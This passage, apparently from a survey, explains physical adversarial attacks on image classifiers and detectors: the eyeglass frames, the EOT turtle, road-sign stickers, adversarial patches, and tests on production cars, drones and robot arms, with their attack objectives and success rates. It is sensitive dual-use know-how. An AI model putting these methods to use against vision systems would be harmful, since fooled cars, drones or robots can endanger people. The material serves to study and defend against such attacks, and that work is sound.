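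Many attackers therefore look for changes that people will see but ignore. Sharif and colleagues chose eyeglasses because wearing them is normal, and the wearer can plausibly blame any failure of recognition on chance. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers like graffiti. Such changes still fit the broad definition of an attack by Wu and colleagues, which requires stealth but allows different formulations of it, though they fit an ℓ∞ budget of a few brightness levels much less well.

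Faint perturbations can survive if the attacker designs them for a particular printer and camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the photographed-print experiment with budgets of 2 to 16 levels. Printing destroyed the perturbations from plain FGSM and PGD. Modified versions of these attacks computed the loss from the model's predictions on the physical images. They used a straight-through estimator, which passes the gradient back as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. In many cases, the modified attacks reduced accuracy on the photos to zero. The same perturbations did poorly on digital images, so they seem to have depended on the distortions of that setup.

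### Eyeglass frames: printable colours and smooth patterns

Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer. They added two penalties to the attack loss, one for colours the printer can't reproduce and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

The first penalty is the non-printability score. If P is a list of printable colours, the score of a colour c is the product of its distances from all of them:

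NPS(c) = ∏ |c − p|, over every p in P

The score is zero if c is on the list, because one of the distances is then zero. The attacker adds up the scores of all the pixels in the pattern. If a printer's list contains the greys 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, a grey of 0.7 scores 0, a grey of 0.8 scores 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015, and white, at 1.0, scores 0.105. A grey of 0.6 scores 0.003, even though a printer that can make 0.5 and 0.7 can presumably make 0.6 too. A short list therefore penalises some colours that would print well.

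To build the list, Sharif and colleagues printed a palette that covered a fifth of the colour space and photographed it. This gave them more than 10,000 colours, which they reduced to 30 to save computation. They also recorded what the printer produced for each colour they requested, then requested whichever one printed closest to the colour they wanted.

The second penalty is total variation, which measures how much each pixel r(i, j) differs from the next one down and the next one across:

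TV(r) = Σ √( (r(i, j) − r(i+1, j))² + (r(i, j) − r(i, j+1))² )

Smooth patterns have low total variation and look more natural. They also survive being photographed better, because sampling noise makes a camera unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels.

The two-input example shows how smooth patterns survive blur better. Suppose the lens replaces each brightness with three quarters of its own value plus a quarter of its neighbour's. The perturbation (−ε, +ε) shrinks by half, so reaching B requires a change of 0.286 instead of 0.143. The perturbation (−ε, −ε) is smooth and passes through unchanged, so reaching C still takes about 0.23. B was easier to reach digitally, but C is easier after this blur.

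For an impersonation, the complete problem is

minimise over r:  Σ J(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photos x of the attacker, t is the person to impersonate, and the weights κ₁ and κ₂ were 0.15 and 0.25. Using many photos makes the pattern less dependent on one pose or expression. The search also shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step, because real glasses move on the face.

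Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents to print. They tested two networks, one that could recognise 10 people and another that could recognise 143. Dodging attacks, where any wrong identity counts as a success, worked in 80% to 100% of photos. Impersonation was less reliable. Of six attempts, each with a randomly chosen target, four worked in 88% to 100% of photos and two in about 16%.

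The wearer behind the 80% figure needed larger frames. With the standard ones, he never fooled the smaller network. Of the three wearers, only he wore glasses in the network's training photos, and Sharif and colleagues suspected that it had learned to associate glasses with him. The test conditions were also mild. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression.

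### Expectation over transformation: the 3D-printed turtle

Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes the second conversion part of the optimisation. Athalye and colleagues choose a distribution of random transformations t, such as rotations and changes of light, and look for an altered input x′ that works well on average:

minimise over x′:  E[ J(t(x′), k) ] + λ · E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

E is the average over random choices of t, J is the cross-entropy loss and k is the target class. The distance d compares the altered and clean inputs after the transformation, since this is how they appear to the camera. This distance uses a colour scale on which equal distances look about equally large to people.

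The attacker can't calculate the average exactly, so each step uses a new sample of transformations. The attacker applies each one to the current input, backpropagates the loss through the transformation to get a gradient, and follows the average of these gradients. PGD would follow the gradient for a single view.

For a 3D object, x is the texture, the pattern of colours on the surface, and t renders the object from a random position. Once the position and lighting are fixed, every pixel of the image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Each step of the search used 40 views and, to save time, could reuse up to 32 from the previous step.

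An attack with a low average loss can still fail from some views. In the random-capture example, with ε = 0.2, B's logit ranges from −0.3 to 0.4 and averages 0.05. B is ahead on average, but the attack still fails 3 times in 7.

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random targets. Across 1,000 random transformations of each altered photo, the network gave the target class 96.4% of the time on average. For 200 textures on computer-drawn 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. They then printed two of the objects and took 100 photos of each from many angles:

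| Printed object | Target class | Classified as the target | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

For the printed objects, the simulated lighting ranged from half to double the normal brightness, and the strength of each colour channel varied by up to ±30%. EOT treated printing errors as another random transformation, so it didn't need the list of printable colours that Sharif's method needs. The simulation allowed any rotation but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the turtle is much better evidence about changes of angle than about changes of distance.

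A wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times as large for the computer-drawn objects as for the flat photographs. EOT cannot help if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, because no perturbation could survive that. It also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will work under conditions outside the chosen distribution.

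### Road-sign stickers: confining the change with a mask

Eykholt and colleagues combined several of these remedies in an attack on road signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, solves

minimise over δ:  λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), t) ]

M is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros everywhere else. The average runs over images xᵢ of the sign, and Tᵢ moves and rotates the perturbation to match the sign in each image. Some of these images were photographs taken from different distances and angles, and others were made with artificial changes such as cropping and brightening. Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely synthetic transformations, like those in the turtle experiment, can miss subtle physical effects.

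They placed the mask in two steps. First, they allowed changes anywhere on the sign but penalised the perturbation's ℓ1 norm, which concentrates it on the places where it has the most effect. Then they drew a mask over those places, shaped it like graffiti or abstract art, and solved the problem again with an ℓ2 penalty. Restricting the perturbation to a mask can mean that a larger change is needed. In the two-input example, if the mask leaves only x₂ free to change, reaching B takes a change of 0.25, the same as with the projector.

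Eykholt and colleagues trained two small sign classifiers, LISA-CNN on 17 American signs and GTSRB-CNN on German signs, with American stop signs in place of the German ones. The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. In the driving tests, a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour filmed the sign from about 250 feet away until the car had passed it, and the classifier received every tenth frame.

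| Change to the stop sign | Classifier and target | Success, stationary | Success, driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN, speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN, speed limit 45 | 66.7% | not reported |
| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN, speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN, speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-like stickers failed five times, always from 10 feet away or less. Stickers on a microwave oven made a general ImageNet classifier label the oven a phone in 9 of 10 positions.

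Eykholt and colleagues measured these rates after cropping every image to the sign by hand, but a car would have to find the sign itself. The cropping became one of the main points in the argument over whether such attacks matter for driving.

### The adversarial patch

The remaining founding experiment frees the perturbation from any particular object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the image with a small, conspicuous picture that draws the classifier's answer to a chosen class. They trained the patch p by solving

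maximise over p:  E[ log P(k | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

P is the probability of the target class k. The function A applies a transformation t, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch and places it at location l in image x. The average runs over transformations, locations and images. This is a version of EOT in which the background also varies, so the patch has to work in scenes that the attacker has never seen.

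In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", the VGG16 network classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed on the table, the classification changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch was trained on five ImageNet networks at once, including VGG16. "Adversarial Patch" also reports digital tests that put patches of various sizes at random places in 400 test images per size. The trained patches worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size.

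Brown and colleagues think the attack works because a classifier must give one label to a photo that may show several things, so it learns to pick out the most prominent item. A patch can be more prominent to the network than any real object. They therefore expected an object detector, which labels each item separately, to label the patch as a toaster without changing its labels for the other items. However, some later patches hide people from detectors.

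The patch can change each pixel by any amount, but only within a limited area. Brown and colleagues argue that an attacker has little reason to hide it, because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a person who notices the sticker may take it for art. Patches disguised to resemble a tie-dye pattern kept much of their effect.

"Adversarial Patch" did not include a printability penalty. The paper suggests that this may be why the printed patch was less effective on a phone app whose model the researchers could not access. On that app, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture. The paper's instructions also advise keeping the printed sticker within 20 degrees of upright, so its robustness to rotation was limited.

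### Do changing viewpoints defeat physical attacks?

In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial signs posed little threat to self-driving cars. A car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches. If a perturbation works from only a few of them, the classifier will label the sign correctly in most frames, and a majority vote over the frames will give the right answer.

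Researchers altered images of stop signs with FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS, printed them and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The target was YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects as well as label them. At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 65% of the clean prints and 29% of those altered with the iterative method. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%, so the attack had almost no effect. In a driving test, YOLO rarely misread an altered sign. It once labelled a sign "sports ball" for two frames and identified it correctly in the others.

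The results at 1.5 metres are weaker evidence than they look, because the detector also missed nearly three quarters of the clean signs. However, FGSM perturbations computed for a separate sign classifier did more harm to YOLO at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the perturbations' coarser patterns, which are easier to see from further away. The distance at which a perturbation works best therefore need not be the closest one.

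About a week later, Athalye (2017) replied in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreeing that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. But when he optimised the picture over random changes of scale, it fooled the network at every scale in the chosen range. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the optimisation made the picture robust to those too. Lu's experiments had tested only attacks that ignored changes of view, so they couldn't show whether an attack designed for such changes would work.

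Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the cat image which survived rotation as well as scaling had obvious visual artefacts. They also ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's images and videos of road signs, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping an image closely to the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector's own boxes are less accurate, so the pattern would appear in a different place each time.

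Eykholt and colleagues later tested the abstract-art stickers with random crops that contained most of the sign. The stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, and any wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. Imprecise cropping weakened the attack but did not stop it. The test answered only part of the objection, since neither network was a detector.

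By December 2017, members of the sceptical group had themselves fooled detectors. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, optimised a pattern over frames from videos of stop signs, much as EOT averages over views. They printed three patterns of different strength. The two milder ones only occasionally fooled Faster R-CNN from a moving car. With the brighter version of the strongest pattern, the detector found the sign in 1 of 35 frames against trees, compared with 29 of 35 for a smaller clean sign. But it found the altered sign in 22 of 24 close frames against the sky. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even when applied digitally.

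The next year, *ShapeShifter* (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and reported stop signs that the detector consistently mistook for chosen objects in real driving tests. This refuted the general claim that changing viewpoints protect detectors. Lu's original finding about standard digital attacks still holds, as does the later finding that robust patterns tend to be conspicuous. Majority voting helps only if the attack fails in most frames. An attack that succeeds 4 times in 7, as in the two-input example, would usually win a vote over many independent frames.

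Making such an object took more work than the formula suggests. EOT needs an accurate model of the real transformations, and *Talk Proposal* (2019) reports that developing ShapeShifter often required going back and forth between designing the perturbation, making it and testing it outdoors. In these tests, researchers were also evaluating their own attacks on models whose weights they had.

### Imitating wear and tear

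More recent designs try to make a large perturbation look unintentional. AdvWT, an attack by Irshad and colleagues, imitates the cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint on old road signs. They first train a generative adversarial network on pictures of clean and damaged signs. The network learns to encode the look of the damage as a list of numbers, called the style code, and to redraw a clean sign with the damage a given code represents. The attacker then adjusts the code step by step to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class.

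Like the mask and the smoothness penalty, the style code limits the search. It allows only changes that look like damage, but those changes can be large and cover much of the sign. AdvWT is untargeted, and it is optimisation-based because, like the Latent Transfer Attack, it searches for a new code for each attack.

Irshad and colleagues report that AdvWT fools classifiers digitally and physically. They stress that damage to a sign lasts until someone repairs or replaces it, whereas a sticker peels off and a laser beam disappears when the attacker leaves. The harmful pattern comes from a search, however, and an attacker would have to reproduce it on the sign, so their description of the perturbations as emerging passively over time fits only ordinary wear. Their results also suggest a use for defenders, because training on AdvWT images improved a model's recognition of signs with real damage.

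## How well do physical attacks work outside the laboratory?

Physical attacks have fooled production cars, consumer drones and robot arms, but the same attack can succeed every time on one product and never on another. Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers use "physical" for anything from pasting a patch into stored images to driving a car past a printed sign.

### Four kinds of physical test

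*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the perturbation, making the object, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. Simulated transformations and rendered scenes replace making and capturing the object with calculations.

| Test | What the researchers do | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
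|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated transformations | paste the perturbation into images and rotate, resize or brighten it at random | the perturbation survives the changes they chose | whether those changes resemble real ones |
| Rendered scenes | compute how the object would look at the angle and in the light of a particular scene | it works across many realistic conditions | errors from printing, and camera effects missing from the renderer |
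| Photographed objects | make the object, film it and run a model on the recording | it survives a real printer and camera | how a complete system would respond |
| Complete systems | let a car, drone or robot react to the object | it changes what the system does | how often it would work in other conditions and, for closed products, why it failed |

Papers do not always label their tests this way. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports results for a "physical patch" against driving software, but the tests use recorded drives. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used two small real vehicles but inserted FGSM and PGD perturbations in software, between the camera and the network. Those attacks were digital, although the experiments also included fake lane lines projected onto the road.

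Attacks that succeed in simulation are often less effective in reality. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions lowered it only to 0.90. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a vehicle camouflage pattern optimised in the driving simulator CARLA succeeded 66% to 73% of the time on a 1:18 scale model car, depending on the type of victim model. The success rate was lower than in simulation, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), however, reports only a slight drop for patterned objects that were optimised under randomly varied lighting to mislead robots.

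Simulation can also miss perturbations that work, so finding no failures in simulation is weak evidence that a system is safe. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared how a simulated robot and a real one responded to perturbations found by a search procedure. The simulation predicted only 67% of the perturbations that drove the real robot out of bounds, and 28 of them had looked harmless in simulation.

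Filming a real object removes this uncertainty about printing and cameras, but the model's output may not control anything. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers filmed a pedestrian from an approaching car. The detector reliably found the pedestrian when they held a blank sheet of paper, but never when the sheet carried the adversarial patch. This shows that the detector failed, but not that a self-driving car would have failed to brake.

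### REAP: realistic patches on real road signs

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built REAP, a benchmark of rendered scenes, from 14,651 road signs in street photographs. For each sign, they worked out the viewing angle from its outline and the lighting from its brightness. A program can then draw any patch onto the sign as it would appear in that photograph. To choose the drawing method, they photographed 44 real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the results.

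The lighting correction replaces each patch brightness P with αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the overall brightness. In the two-input example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 leave the clean input (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. The adversarial input (0.3, 0.7), which the classifier labels B, becomes (0.38, 0.62). B's logit falls from 0.4 to −0.16, so the classifier's label returns to A.

Hingun and colleagues computed patches with white-box access to three types of detector. They computed each patch from 50 photographs, and it had to work on a whole class of signs, such as all octagonal ones. For comparison, they ran a simpler test, common in earlier papers, in which they pasted a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. A patch succeeded if the detector missed or mislabelled a sign that it had recognised without the patch.

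| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, REAP | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, trained on patches | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |

The small patch is a 10-inch square, and the large one is two 10-by-20-inch rectangles. For the simple test, the researchers optimised the patches on that test's own images, so the table compares two whole evaluation methods rather than the same patch under two conditions.

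The simple test overstated success in every row and did not reliably show which signs were easiest to attack. Lighting explained much of the gap, and the viewing angle mattered less. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting correction, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. That holds for the small patch, but the large one still succeeded against each of the three undefended detectors on more than 80% of signs. The large patch is about the size of those used in earlier stop-sign attacks, so REAP doesn't contradict those results. The researchers argue that patches this large would attract attention, but that doesn't lower the success rate.

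The low figure for the defended detector also depends on the attack. A separate patch for each sign raised the success rate from 5.1% to 16.0%. Hingun and colleagues found the defence surprisingly strong and called for further research before anyone relies on it.

### Testing production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The few later tests on cars also covered only one car model each, so nobody knew how widely the attacks worked. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore tested four recent cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). To protect the manufacturers, they reveal only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

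Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and that had already worked, in printed form, on models other than the one the attacker used. These were a detector version of Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) by Eykholt and colleagues, SIB ("Seeing isn't Believing") and FTE ("Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles"). None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of their published success rates, and the rebuilt SIB did better than the original, so errors in rebuilding the attacks are unlikely to explain the later results.

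The team computed each attack on two open detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the attacks for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. One car could recognise both signs, one only stop signs, and two only speed-limit signs. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The team tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in sunshine. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

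Only two of the 30 combinations worked (6.7%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Both successes involved the same car's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs. One was RP2, although its original transfer rate was only 18.9%. FTE failed on all four, although its original rate was 89.8% and it had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car.

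### Why a car can remember a sign it no longer sees

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory after they were out of view. To check, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

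This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because a single correct detection on the approach can defeat the attack. It makes a fake sign easier, because one false detection is enough. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Wang and colleagues estimate the overall success rates as:

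hiding a sign:  f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

showing a fake sign:  1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

In the random-capture version of the two-input example, an attack with ε = 0.2 succeeded 4 times in 7. At that rate, an attack would hide a sign in all five stretches 6% of the time, but would produce a fake sign in at least one of them 98.6% of the time.

The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a sign that fools the detector at one moment will often fool it a second later, because the light and the viewing angle have hardly changed. The true rate is therefore higher than the formula gives for hiding and lower for fakes. The slow rooftop runs also gave each car many more chances to recognise the sign than it would have had on a road, since a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but under 4 seconds at 30 mph.

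Memory can't explain all of the attack failures, because the car that showed no such memory resisted all six versions of the stop-sign attack. Two of the versions fooled another car, which did have it.

### Separating printing from transfer

The attacks were white-box for YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, but not for the cars, whose software is closed. If an attack failed on a car, the pattern may have lost its effect when printed and filmed, the car's network may have been too different from the open one, or the pattern may have fooled the network in some frames without changing the display.

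Wang and colleagues also tested printed stop signs outdoors on open models, which helps to separate these causes:

| Test of the printed signs | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to compute the attack, average over frames | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| The same model, with memory taken into account | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Six other open models, average over frames | 42.6% | 38.9% | 35.7% |
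| The six other models, with memory taken into account | 14.5% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| Four production cars, both signs | 10% | 10% | 0% |

The first row shows that the attacks still worked after being printed and filmed. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from beyond 20 metres. But it worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and that range alone is enough for the attack to fail against a system that remembers signs it has already detected.

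On other open models, RP2 and FTE lost about a quarter of their per-frame success, and SIB lost more than half. Memory then removed about two thirds of the remaining success on those models. The rates in the fourth row are already close to those on the cars, which supports Wang and colleagues' view that memory is a major factor. However, nobody outside the manufacturers knows how far the cars' networks differ from the six open ones, so the test can't show how much of the failure on the cars came from transfer.

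### Fake signs on production cars

If memory helps fake signs, they should work better than hidden signs on real cars. Tests on open models had already suggested this. With memory taken into account, SIB's fake stop signs had a success rate of 64.2% on other models, compared with 12.4% for its hidden stop signs.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the earlier study, then tested fake signs on cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their attack, DiffSign, uses a diffusion model to search for a picture that YOLO v5 labels as a chosen sign but that people would take for graffiti or an advertisement. One example has a ghost in place of the word "STOP".

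In outdoor recordings, 60-centimetre posters fooled the detector in 83.3% of frames. The success rate for stop signs fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 47.8% at night, but the rate for fake speed-limit signs stayed above 96% in all conditions. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the sign-recognition systems of two production cars.

DiffSign's 97% and the earlier attacks' 6.7% are not directly comparable, because the tests used different cars and different tasks. Both sets of patterns came from open models and had to transfer to closed ones, so keeping a model closed does not by itself stop a physical attack.

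### Drones and robots

In the car tests, the sign display did not change how the driver approached the sign. When a model's output controls the machine, however, each error changes what the camera records next, which can help the attacker. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used patterns printed on umbrellas to attack drones that follow a person. The pattern makes the tracking network lock onto a small part of the umbrella. The drone treats the smaller box as a sign that the person is moving away, so it flies closer.

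The first tests used networks to which the attackers had white-box access. For safety, an operator carried the drone forward by hand until the tracking box had regained its original size. Umbrellas with nested patterns, which keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches, brought the drone within half a metre in every trial on two networks. Umbrellas without nesting brought it within nine metres every time, but never within half a metre.

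Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro, which started 12 metres away, came within nine metres in 60% of flights, close enough for a net gun, but never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir, which follow at about two metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. Only one of the umbrella patterns worked on these drones, a roughly human-shaped one without nesting. The crashes would have been hard to predict from the pattern's digital tests, where it averaged just 18.2% on other networks, on a demanding score that combines many thresholds.

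Robot arms have also proved vulnerable. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes tests on an arm controlled by OpenVLA, an open model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The attacker had partial access to the model. An 18-centimetre printed patch facing the camera cut the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

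These trials compared the patch with no patch, so part of the drop could come from having an unfamiliar object in view. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) controls for this in its benchmark tests, where OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks with no patch, 39.5% with a harmless patch and 100% under the white-box attack. An effect the size of the harmless patch's would explain less than half of the drop on the real arm. In a separate demonstration in the same paper, a real arm stopped when researchers put the printed patch in view, resumed when they removed it and stopped again when they put it back.

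An attacker can display a patch on a screen instead of printing it. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), patches on a phone screen steered a physical driving platform by an average of 20.5 degrees to the left or 13.1 degrees to the right.

The rest of the system can also reduce the effect of errors. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a patch made a real robot fail in every one of a small number of runs, but notes that smoothing a robot's movements can partly compensate for bad decisions. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier work on driving software in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included.

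### What the label predicts

The perturbation in a physical attack has to survive a sensor, and one computed without allowing for this will probably weaken. Even for attacks designed for the physical world, the label "physical" is a poor guide to the success rate. On REAP, the rate for Faster R-CNN ranged from 5% to 82%, depending on the size of the patch and how the detector was trained. In the car tests, RP2 patterns computed on Faster R-CNN always hid the stop sign from one car but never hid the speed-limit sign from it.

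A low physical success rate also doesn't show that a model resists digital attacks. In *Off the Rails*, a patch lowered one driving planner's score by at most 3.3%, but digital attacks substantially degraded the same planner's performance.

The digital or physical label is more useful for judging who could carry out an attack. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World*, consider physical attacks increasingly more threatening than digital ones. Physical attacks can be more threatening even if they succeed less often, because a digital attacker has to get altered data into the system, while anyone can put up a poster beside a road.

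## What does it cost to aim at a chosen answer?

A targeted attack usually needs a larger perturbation than an untargeted one, because fewer outputs count as a success. In tests by Carlini and Wagner, the hardest target needed an ℓ2 change about twice as large as the easiest on handwritten digits, and about seven times as large on ImageNet. Evaluators still often target particular classes when any error would count, because a targeted search can find errors that an untargeted search misses.

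### The two losses

An untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label y, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on the chosen label t. Kurakin and colleagues write both as update rules for the same iterative method:

untargeted:  xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ, y)) )

targeted:  xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ − α · sign(∇J(xₖ, t)) )

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ only in the label and the sign in front of α. The step size α, the projection P and the budget can stay the same.

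An untargeted attack succeeds wherever some class outscores the correct class y, while a targeted attack succeeds only in the part of that region where the target class t outscores every other class. The nearest point in that part can't be closer to the original input than the nearest point in the whole region, so the smallest targeted perturbation is never smaller than the smallest untargeted one. The two are equal if t is the closest wrong class.

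With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same. A malware detector that doesn't label a file "malicious" has to label it "benign". The probabilities of the true class y and the target class t add up to one, so lowering one raises the other, and the two update rules take identical steps.

The two-input classifier has three classes, so the perturbation needed depends on the target. From (0.5, 0.5), reaching B takes a perturbation of 0.143 in ℓ∞ or 0.2 in ℓ2, and reaching C takes 0.229 or 0.3. An untargeted attack can stop at B, so targeting C requires a perturbation 1.6 times as large in ℓ∞ and 1.5 times as large in ℓ2.

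With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, an untargeted attack can reach class B. An attack aimed at C can get no further than (0.3, 0.3), where C's logit is still 0.5 below A's. C's logit is higher at that corner than anywhere else within the budget, so a better solver wouldn't help. An evaluator who tried only C as a target would record this input as robust, even though an untargeted attack can fool the classifier.

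### The easiest, average and hardest target

Carlini and Wagner measured the cost on real networks by attacking every wrong class in turn. For each image they recorded the class that needed the smallest perturbation and the class that needed the largest. For the average case, they picked a wrong class at random. Their own attacks succeeded on every image in every case, with these average perturbations:

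| Data and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ0 | 48 pixels | 410 pixels | 5,200 pixels |

The gap between the easiest and hardest target classes is much wider on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, than on the two datasets with ten. A larger set of classes is more likely to include both a wrong answer close to the true one, such as a similar breed of dog, and one far from it.

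The difference between targets also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the hardest target requires a change 2.5 times as large as the easiest in ℓ∞, but more than 100 times as large in ℓ0. Even the hardest target needs an ℓ∞ change of only 0.01, or two to three brightness levels out of 255, so an undefended network offers little protection against a targeted attacker who can change every pixel slightly.

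Two details of the method affect the ratios. Carlini and Wagner approximated the ImageNet extremes by sampling 100 target classes, so the true extremes are probably further apart. Their CIFAR-10 network also misclassified about 20% of the clean images, and the easiest attack on these needs no change. Excluding them would raise the easiest figure from 0.17 to about 0.21.

Fixing the target hinders weaker solvers far more than stronger ones. When Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with many perturbation sizes, it caused a misclassification for every ImageNet image, but it reached a random target for only 2% of them and the hardest target for none. The iterative version reached the hardest target for 98%, with a perturbation about three times as large as that of Carlini and Wagner's own attack. FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, which is probably a poor guide over the longer distance to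 a remote class.

### Aiming at the least likely class

Untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers often produced uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues designed their least-likely-class method to avoid these errors by targeting a very different class, so that a classifier might mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

This targeted attack caused more misclassifications than the untargeted iterative method, although its task was harder. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels, none of the digital images were still classified correctly after the targeted attack, compared with 26.5% after the untargeted one. With a limit of 2 levels, the figures were 20.6% and 28.4%. Each figure comes from a separate random sample of about 100 images, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 8 levels is too large to be due to chance.

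The order reversed on photos of printed images, as in the earlier results for 16 levels. At 4 levels, the network correctly classified 75.8% of the targeted photos, barely fewer than the 76.8% of clean photos in the same test. In the untargeted method's test, it correctly classified 48.0% of the attacked photos and 63.7% of the clean ones.

All these figures count images that lost their correct label, whether or not they received the chosen one, so they don't measure how hard it is to reach the least likely class. They do show that, at least on digital images, aiming for one particular error can be a better way to cause an error of any kind.

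### Why evaluators aim when any error will do

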